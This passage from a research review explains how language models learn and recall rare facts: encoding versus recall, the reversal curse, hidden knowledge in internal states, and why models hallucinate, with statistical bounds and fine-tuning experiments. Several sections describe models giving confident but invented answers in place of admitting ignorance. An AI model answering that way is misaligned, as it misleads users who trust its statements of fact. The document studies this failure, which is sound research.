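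Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, while Gu and colleagues' model learned almost nothing after 3,000. Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on the rest of the training text and the size of the model, as well as the number of exposures. This makes the document counts that Kandpal and colleagues used harder to interpret, because ten relevant documents in a few hundred billion tokens may teach a model more than ten documents in ten trillion, unless the model is also larger.

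The thresholds of 30% or 40% apply to very small models and aren't estimates for large ones. Sharp jumps also seem less likely on real text. All the invented people appeared equally often, so they crossed the threshold together. Real facts vary in frequency, and if each has its own threshold, average accuracy would rise gradually with the number of documents, which is the pattern Kandpal and colleagues found.

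Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps in models' ability to calculate the slope of a line between two points when they varied how much of the training text taught it. So the effect isn't limited to memorized facts, at least in small models.

### Too few ways of saying it

The wording of the training text also affects whether a model can recall what it has encoded. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this with 100,000 invented people in *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier part of the same series. Each person had one six-sentence biography, always with the same wording and sentence order. After pretraining on all the biographies, the model could complete a sentence such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on" with the right date.

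The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it about the other half. Its accuracy was close to zero, and making it larger or training it for longer didn't help. The model had encoded the facts but couldn't recall them.

Accuracy rose sharply when the training text contained several versions of each biography, or the same sentences in a different order. To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the network's internal activity. They found that the network attached a person's details to the name when the biographies varied, but spread them over the biography's other words when it saw only one version.

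When a biography's sentences always come in the same order, the model reads the birth date, birth city, university and major before it has to predict the employer. It can link the employer to that whole sequence and still get a very low loss. A question that supplies only the name then lacks the sequence that would trigger the answer. When the sentences come in a different order each time, only the name reliably comes before the employer.

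This matters for rare facts because they tend to be worded in only a few ways. Ten websites that copy one encyclopedia entry show the model where the composer was born ten times, but always in the same words. Three independently written articles might teach it more. Developers can also have another model rewrite rare documents in different words before training.

Real models are unlikely to fail as completely as the one in this experiment. When some of the invented people had many varied biographies, as celebrities do on the web, the model also answered questions about people with only one biography more accurately. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy on the other half to 87%. Web text contains many celebrities and many questions with answers, so training on it teaches a model to link facts to names.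 This may help the model answer questions about an obscure composer with a single biography.

### When the model reads it

A network has to learn to link facts to names, and until it does, it learns little from reading about individuals. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), by Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, follows this process in a 44-million-parameter model trained on synthetic biographies. The researchers tested the model on each person's details using sentence patterns it had never seen used for that person, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a memorized sentence.

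The model first learned general statistics, such as which cities were possible birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued at the level of a model that knew these statistics but nothing about any individual. It started learning who was born where only after this plateau. With ten times as many people, the plateau lasted about six and a half times as long.

The network was changing during the plateau even though its answers weren't improving. Attention, the part of the network that draws information from earlier tokens, was learning to use the person's name when predicting a detail. To test whether the plateau occurred because this took time to learn, Zucchet and colleagues copied the attention patterns from a model that had passed the plateau into a new model. The new model started learning about individuals without a plateau.

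Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau, because the model could learn from the frequent people how to use names. But after the plateau, it learned the rare people more slowly. Moderately uneven data was the best compromise in a single run. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked even better.

In a large language model's training data, famous people are presumably the equivalent of the small group. Zucchet and colleagues think that similar plateaus occur with natural text, and that the model mostly loses what it reads about individuals before a plateau ends. If so, it could lose what it read in some of the composer's ten mentions because they came too early in training.

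That loss is probably small for ordinary facts about people. Chang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained as much from each exposure after 170 billion tokens as it did after 1.5 trillion. The necessary machinery therefore seems to be in place by 170 billion tokens, which is only about 2% of a 7.4-trillion-token run. Plateaus could last much longer for unusual kinds of information that the model rarely has to look up.

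Zucchet and colleagues also found that as soon as the model began to recall facts about individuals, it began giving confident but wrong details about people who weren't in its training data. Before that, it had spread probability over the possible answers according to how common each one was.

Fine-tuning a model on the missing people to fill gaps afterwards can erase what it already knows. When Zucchet and colleagues tried this, the model's knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies from the original training text helped the model recover some of the lost knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop. Knowledge didn't collapse when the model was fine-tuned on a subset of the original people, so the new facts caused the collapse, not the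 extra training itself.

The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the model could still look up names but that the stored details had been damaged. The researchers reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention, where learning new pairs of items corrupted the old ones. They attribute the collapse to the feed-forward layers, which store much of this information. This looks like the same kind of interference that Huang and colleagues describe, with every batch now about the new people. The experiment used only a small model, and one with billions of parameters might have enough spare capacity to lose less.

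## Is rare knowledge missing or only hard to recall?

A model may name the wrong town as the composer's birthplace because it never stored the right one or because it can't retrieve what it stored. Accuracy scores don't separate these causes, so Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to distinguish them. The leading models of late 2025 had stored nearly all of its facts but often failed to give them when asked. All the facts come from Wikipedia, so the result may not hold for much rarer ones.

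### Testing encoding and knowledge separately

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model receives the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, which stops just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. In the other, the same opening is followed by a direct question about the bassist's name.

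Four questions test whether the model knows the fact without seeing the article. Two ask which bassist formed the band, one in words close to Wikipedia's and the other in everyday language. The other two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before the answer) and eight times without it. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without reasoning, and it knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Combining these results gives five profiles, and the table shows how the facts divide among them for two leading models and two of Google's smaller, openly published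 Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
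| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. But Gemini 3 Pro encoded 26% of the facts without being able to recall them directly, and GPT-5 did the same with 34%.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one test but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each knowledge question would pass all four for only 72% of facts. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked in Wikipedia's direction and 74% when asked in reverse, but only about 65% in both directions. Someone who asks only the direct question will therefore see fewer failures than the headline figure suggests.

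Larger models seem to store more facts and recall a larger share of them, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale increases storage without necessarily improving recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model encoded about five times as many facts as the smallest. It directly recalled about 47% of the facts it had encoded, compared with about 6% for the smallest. Recall failures still rose from 13% of all facts tested in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, because the largest had encoded many more facts that it could fail to recall.

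The gap between rare and popular facts came mostly from weaker recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, which works out to about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so weaker recall accounts for about 21 of the 24 percentage points between the two groups.

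Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the Wikipedia-like wording with the everyday one, and none showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. This counts against the common claim that a model can recall a fact when asked in one wording but not in another. But each question had only two wordings, and the tests compared overall success, so they could miss an effect that made some facts easier to recall and just as many harder. Reversing the question had a much clearer effect than rewording it.

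### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed how extreme this effect can be. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts that supplied the description, but the right description for 0.1% of prompts that supplied the name.

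The model also failed in the reverse experiment, where the answer was a name, which is easier to match exactly than a description. After training on sentences that put the name first, it never produced the name from the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Paraphrasing the training sentences didn't help, since every paraphrase kept the original order. The same models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they are able to make the inference.

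Models may fail to recall facts in reverse because they learn by predicting the next token. A sentence that gives Hawthorne's name before the title of his work trains the model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, scored about 80% on a reversed task, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0%.

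The effect is milder for real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it was right at least once in ten attempts only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, but the web probably has few sentences that mention Pfeiffer before Cruise.

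Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law, by which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely. A well-known fact is likely to appear in both orders, but an obscure one may appear in only one. They propose training on each text a second time with the word order reversed and names left intact.

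Models can often recognize the answer to a reversed question even when they can't produce it. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six models on invented facts that gave a name first and then a description. The models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% when asked for the name that fit a description. When they could choose from four names, they scored between 65% and 78%, compared with 25% for guessing. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

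That conclusion seems too strong. A multiple-choice question gives the names, so a model can start from each name and recall what it learned about that person, which only requires recall in the original direction. Lin and colleagues found signs that models do this. When they asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name, even when the question gave only a description.

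When facts put the description first, the models correctly answered 85% to 94% of open questions asking for the name, but scored close to chance when they had to pick the same name from four options. One model stated that another person on the list, Xavier Pendleton, had composed "Abyssal Melodies". Failing a multiple-choice test therefore isn't good evidence that a model lacks a fact, though passing one is good evidence that it has stored something about the fact.

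### Supplying the first token of the answer

A smaller hint than a list of options can also bring out an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started each model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models on three sets of English trivia questions, using only questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. This token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when the model had ranked the right token second to fifth, but fewer than a third when the model had ranked it below the top thousand.

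The first token of the correct answer could help a model guess something it doesn't know. For example, a model that knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics could still guess Paris from a "P". To test for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. They matched the pairs so that the model had found the two tokens about equally likely beforehand, and they used only questions where the correct first token wasn't among the model's likely choices. If the correct token only narrowed the guess, the model should have been equally confident continuing from either token. The four models in this test were more confident after the correct token on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

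So some of the corrected answers reflect stored knowledge, but the preference is modest, and guessing probably explains many of the others. The models also couldn't use this knowledge without help. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it gained little, because it was usually more confident in the answer that continued its own wrong start. In the composer example, the model would be able to finish the name of his home town if given the first syllable, but would still prefer the wrong town if left to choose.

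### Knowledge in internal states

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and scored every candidate in several ways. Their measure of knowledge is

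K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Some scores used only information observable from outside the model, such as the probability it assigned to an answer or its response when asked whether the answer was true. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The researchers trained the probe on other questions so that it couldn't learn the tested facts itself.

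One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two right candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in three pairs by the answers' probabilities, in five by the model's own judgments, and in all eight by the probe.

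Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside score, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 samples. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random ranking would sometimes do the same, especially with few wrong candidates. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording per question, so another prompt might have led the model to produce some of these answers.

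Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. Picking the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0%, but a real system doesn't have the right answer to add. Reinforcement learning likewise can't reward an answer that never appears in the rollouts.

### Why reasoning helps with one-step facts

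Reasoning is the most practical of these aids, since it needs neither a hint nor access to the network's internals. In WikiProfile, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, which is surprising because a question about a birthplace has no steps to work through. They recovered at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which left a gap of 12.5 points between the two. It also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

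Calderon and colleagues checked how consistently the models gave right answers, because reasoning could help just by making answers more varied, so that one of eight is right by luck. Models trained to reason became more consistent when they reasoned, which luck can't explain. Three of the Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent. Training may therefore matter, although the model families also differ in other ways.

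Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how reasoning helps recall, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k even with 100 samples per question, and in some cases nearly doubled it, so it helped the models reach answers that they rarely or never reached through repeated sampling without reasoning. Multi-step questions didn't benefit more than simple ones.

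Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation, since the network runs again for every token it writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simple questions about people and products. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. But filler stopped helping beyond a certain length, and it never fully matched real reasoning across larger numbers of samples.

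The facts that a model writes down while reasoning also help it recall the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that revealed the answer and gave the rest of the list to the model with reasoning off. It still answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, short lists like this provided most of the benefit of reasoning. In effect, the model recreates the encyclopedia context in which it learned the fact.

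However, the context a model writes in its reasoning may contain false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would produce such a gap even if the false facts didn't cause the wrong answers. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, the gap remained but looked much smaller. The remaining gap fits the idea that invented facts mislead the model, though a bad attempt could also produce both errors independently. Asked for an obscure composer's home town, a model might recall his teacher and conservatory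 and work out the town from them, or it might invent a teacher and arrive at the wrong town.

### Rarer facts than WikiProfile covers

The finding that leading models encode 95% or more of facts depends heavily on which facts Calderon and colleagues chose. They wanted facts that even small models had a chance of encoding, so they took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Developers favor Wikipedia as training text and other websites copy it widely, so even the least-viewed fifth of these pages is better covered than most of what appears on the web. Page views are also a poor guide to which of two obscure subjects appears more often in training text, so the 94.5% figure can't show how quickly encoding falls as facts get rarer.

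The encoding test may also overstate how much models have stored. The article openings are typically about 100 words long, and a capable model might use them to work out an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts when given the same openings, so the openings alone don't reveal most of the answers. But a larger model knows more about related people and places and can make better guesses. Researchers could check for this by giving models openings from articles about events after their training ended. Any correct answers would have to be guesses, and their rate would show how much to subtract from the encoding score.

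A model may store a fact in a form it can barely use. Allen-Zhu and Li's model could complete the invented biographies it was trained on but couldn't answer questions about them, even after fine-tuning. Under WikiProfile's criteria, these would count as recall failures, but the cause was how the model had stored the facts. Calderon and colleagues are right that such failures need a remedy other than more storage, but training after pretraining won't necessarily fix them all.

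*Inside-Out* offers some evidence about harder facts, though only in small models. For 56% of its questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. By a strict count, Gekhman and colleagues found clear signs of hidden knowledge in 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those failures. A better probe might find more, but most of the failures showed no evidence that the model had stored the answer.

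If the composer has a Wikipedia article, a leading model has probably encoded his birthplace, so its wrong answers are more likely to be failures of recall. Neither study measured anything comparable to a birthplace mentioned only in a concert programme. Chang and colleagues observed forgetting during pretraining, so it is quite possible that the model kept nothing from that one mention.

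## Why do models guess instead of admitting ignorance?

If a model retained nothing from the one concert programme that named a composer's home town, it could answer "I don't know", but it usually names a town instead. This is partly because pretraining fits the model to real text, where writers state birthplaces far more often than they say they don't know them. Fine-tuning can make the guessing worse if the model learns to imitate answers it has no basis for.

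In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when he was born.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a calibrated model must produce false statements at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. The rate depends on singletons (monofacts in the paper), which are facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

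The proof relies on the Good–Turing estimate, a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, in which 200 people appear once each and another 100 people appear eight times each. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday, because this happens only when the person appeared once. By the same reasoning, the next statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about a new person.

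The 20% is a share of statements, not people. Two-thirds of the 300 people in this example are singletons, but the others come up more often.

A calibrated model has to allow for these new people, so it assigns about 20% of its probability to birthdays that were not in its training data. It has no information about which dates are right, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right date. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements.

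Kalai and Vempala express this as a lower bound:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − corrections

Miscalibration is how far the model is from perfect calibration. For a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, the corrections total 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, plus 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents.

The first correction is tiny for statements about who ate which sandwich, where and why, because so many false combinations are possible. For birthdays, it is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so this version of the bound is uninformative when the singleton rate is 20%.

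### From classifying statements to writing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a tighter bound by comparing writing with an easier task. A classifier receives a statement and has to decide whether it is valid. Half the statements it receives are true ones from real text, and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job if it accepts statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. The paper sets the threshold at one divided by the number of possible errors and proves that

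error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − valid answers/possible errors − miscalibration

Both kinds of classification mistake lead to false text. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes write it. If the classifier rejects true statements, a calibrated model still gives all the rejected statements, taken together, the same probability that they have in real text. The true ones can't account for much of this probability, because they are few and each has a probability below the threshold, so the rest must go to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the classifier's test.

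In the birthday example, suppose 20% of questions are about people whose birthdays the model has never read. The best it can do is give every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier then rejects all the dates, including the right ones, so it misclassifies half of the statements about these people, or 10% of all statements. Doubling this gives 20%. The correction for valid answers is 2/364, about half a percentage point, because the paper counts both the right date and "I don't know" as valid.

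If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthday statements, this is about 1.5 points, so the guaranteed error rate is at least 18%. With one million, it is about 12 points, and the guaranteed rate is at least 8%. The paper also proves that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to 20%, so the bound can't be raised by much.

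### When the bound applies

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, where knowing one answer doesn't help to predict another. Birthdays are a good example. Birthplaces are less arbitrary, and a model that uses clues such as a surname can make fewer errors than the bound implies. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger.

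The bound is also weak if the model is badly calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it predicts real text very badly. A system that looks up questions in a fixed database and declines all others doesn't hallucinate either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, but they expect it in base models because the pretraining loss favours calibration. The miscalibration term in their theorem is the slope of that loss as the probabilities of all the likelier statements are scaled together, so it should be near zero once training has settled.

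*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that writing one token at a time isn't the underlying cause of guessing, though it is a popular explanation. According to that explanation, once a model has written "Adam Kalai was born on", it has to continue with a date, whether or not it knows the right one. Kalai and Vempala point out that "never mind, I have no idea" is an unlikely continuation because real documents rarely contain one like it. But a model that learned the same distribution by another method would make the same errors, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token. Kalai and Vempala allow that working token by token may cause extra errors in current networks, because some openings are hard to complete correctly with limited computation.

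The theorem uses singletons only to estimate how many people a model has never read about. It does not imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model could memorize every one and still invent birthdays for people it has never read about. Kalai and Vempala also say that there is no statistical reason for models to make errors about facts that appear more than once. Their example is references to academic articles, which usually appear in several places because researchers want others to find them. When a model invents a reference, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

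So the bound doesn't explain wrong answers about a composer whose birthplace appears ten times in the training data. It becomes relevant if the model has forgotten all ten mentions, because the model then has no more information about him than about someone who never appeared. Forgetting and limited capacity can make a model guess about many more facts than the singleton rate suggests.

More training text won't necessarily reduce the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once often stays about the same as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which may turn some repeated facts into singletons.

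### Testing the bound and breaking calibration

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns trained models on data with a known share of singletons. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and then had it generate 10,000 records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to 50%.

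Perfectly calibrated models would have produced more false records than these models did. The results are still consistent with the theory, because the models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, which lowers the bound. But the singleton rate alone can be a poor estimate of how often an actual model hallucinates.

The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation for the trend. When the number of records is fixed, a dataset with more singletons covers more films. A bigram model then has more chances to join the beginning of one record to the end of another, which would produce more false records whatever the Good–Turing estimate was.

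Miao and Kearns next deliberately miscalibrated the models. They gave extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training records, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. When they gave every record the same extra weight, the benefit disappeared because this restored the original relative frequencies.

A similar effect appeared in T5-Small, a small language model, when it was fine-tuned on synthetic biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each in the last third of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular detail stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

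The effect of timing differed between networks. In two versions of GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of today's chatbots, early repetition reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, but late repetition increased them. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot developer could expect.

These results support the prediction that a model can hallucinate less if it is less calibrated, but the method wouldn't help someone who asks about an obscure composer. The researchers measured hallucinations in text that the models wrote without being asked a question. In that setting, a model can make fewer errors just by writing more often about the repeated people, a bias that Miao and Kearns warn about. When a user's question fixes the subject, the model needs either the fact or a way to decline.

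### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to guess instead of declining to answer. According to The Decoder, he described fine-tuning as teaching a model how to use the facts it has already stored. If a training example includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the model has stored the answer, it learns to give stored answers. But if the question is about the name of the film with Han Solo and the model has never stored the title, it learns to answer even when it lacks the information.

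Goldberg makes the same argument in more detail. A model fine-tuned on a question whose answer it doesn't know may memorize the question and answer together, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn something more general, to produce text that looks like an answer. Developers want fine-tuning to generalize, but in this case generalizing leads the model to guess.

People who write training examples can't easily avoid teaching a model to guess, because they don't know what it has stored. Suppose a musicologist writes an example that correctly gives an obscure composer's birthplace. If the model has stored nothing about that composer, it may learn to answer any question about an obscure musician's origins with a plausible town.

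The mismatch can also train a model to withhold facts it has stored. Goldberg discusses training an open model on answers from one of OpenAI's GPT models. The two have probably stored different facts, so the open model may learn to invent answers when only the GPT model has the relevant facts, and to decline questions it could have answered itself.

Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced, arguing that the training answers are correct, so each one should make the model more accurate. One added that fine-tuning often changes the whole network, in which case the model could store new facts as it does in pretraining. The disagreement is about side effects, since fine-tuning could teach the model a new fact and still make its other answers worse.

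### Fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested for such side effects. They trace the idea to several people, including Schulman, Goldberg and Leo Gao (as early as 2021). They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and questions made from Wikidata, such as who founded an organization or where a place is.

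To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions with answers. They recorded one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact highly known if all ten greedy answers were right, maybe known if only some were, and weakly known if no greedy answer was right but at least one sampled answer was. If all 170 answers were wrong, the fact was unknown. The composer's birthplace would be weakly known. About 36% of the facts were unknown and 17% were weakly known.

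The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size and tested it on other facts. The table shows its accuracy when they stopped training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, and when they continued for 50 passes.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, best point | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
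|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes of training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong (last two columns), although the base model had answered these correctly with every prompt. The same amount of training on highly known facts did almost no harm, so the length of training can't explain the damage by itself.

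The damage appeared late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy peaked at 43.0%, by which point the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. It then fell to 38.8% as the model learned the rest. Removing the unknown examples hardly changed the peak but prevented most of the fall. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern across all their mixtures with a formula:

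accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × share known and learned − 8.3 × share unknown and learned

Both shares are fractions of the whole fine-tuning set, so each unknown fact that the model learned lowered accuracy slightly more than each known one raised it. The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. The effect also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the fine-tuning set, though it was less than half as large. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

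When a model was trained on weakly known facts, its accuracy on other weakly known facts doubled from 8.6% to 17.2% between the best stopping point and 50 passes through the training data. Over the same period, its accuracy on highly known facts fell by more than 20 points. Imitation can apparently improve recall of facts like the composer's birthplace, but few developers would accept such a large loss of accuracy on highly known facts.

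The experiment shows that fine-tuning on unknown facts is harmful, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned a habit of making things up. The models were trained without examples of declining to answer, and the most striking losses were on questions the base model could already answer correctly. Those losses could come from learning to answer without consulting stored facts, or from damage to the stored facts, which Zucchet and colleagues observed in a much smaller model.

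Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan provide some support for the first explanation in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024). They found that fine-tuning on lesser-known facts lowered factual accuracy by 5–10%, although every example was true. Their mathematical analysis shows how a model can learn from such examples to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even if it has encoded the right one. This can happen even when the model saw all the facts during pretraining.

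Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". With half the examples relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined 41%. With the original answers, it got 43% right and 57% wrong. Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers but lost about a sixth of the right ones. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes, so there was no late decline with the relabelled examples.

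Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short questions. They suggest that developers stop training early or filter out unknown facts, and report that Llama 3's developers matched its fine-tuning examples to what it had learned in pretraining. Filtering is harder for long answers, where one paragraph may contain both familiar and unfamiliar facts.

### What models do with unfamiliar questions

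Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the imitation argument more directly by looking at questions the model couldn't answer. They proposed that a model trained on unfamiliar examples can still lower its loss by matching the mix of answers in those examples, which is the best it can do without using the question. The model would then fall back on this mix whenever it was given an unfamiliar question later.

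Researchers tested whether unfamiliar fine-tuning examples determine how a model guesses by training two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the familiar questions kept this even spread, but the right answers to the unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C. Only the unfamiliar examples differed between the two training sets, so they must have determined how the models guessed.

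The researchers then used trivia questions and measured how unfamiliar each one was by counting how many of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. When they fine-tuned on the correct answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly declined to answer instead.

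A third model trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but attached to questions at random. It declined to answer familiar questions about as often as unfamiliar ones. The refusals in a fine-tuning set therefore have to match what the particular model doesn't know, and a set built for one model may be wrong for another.

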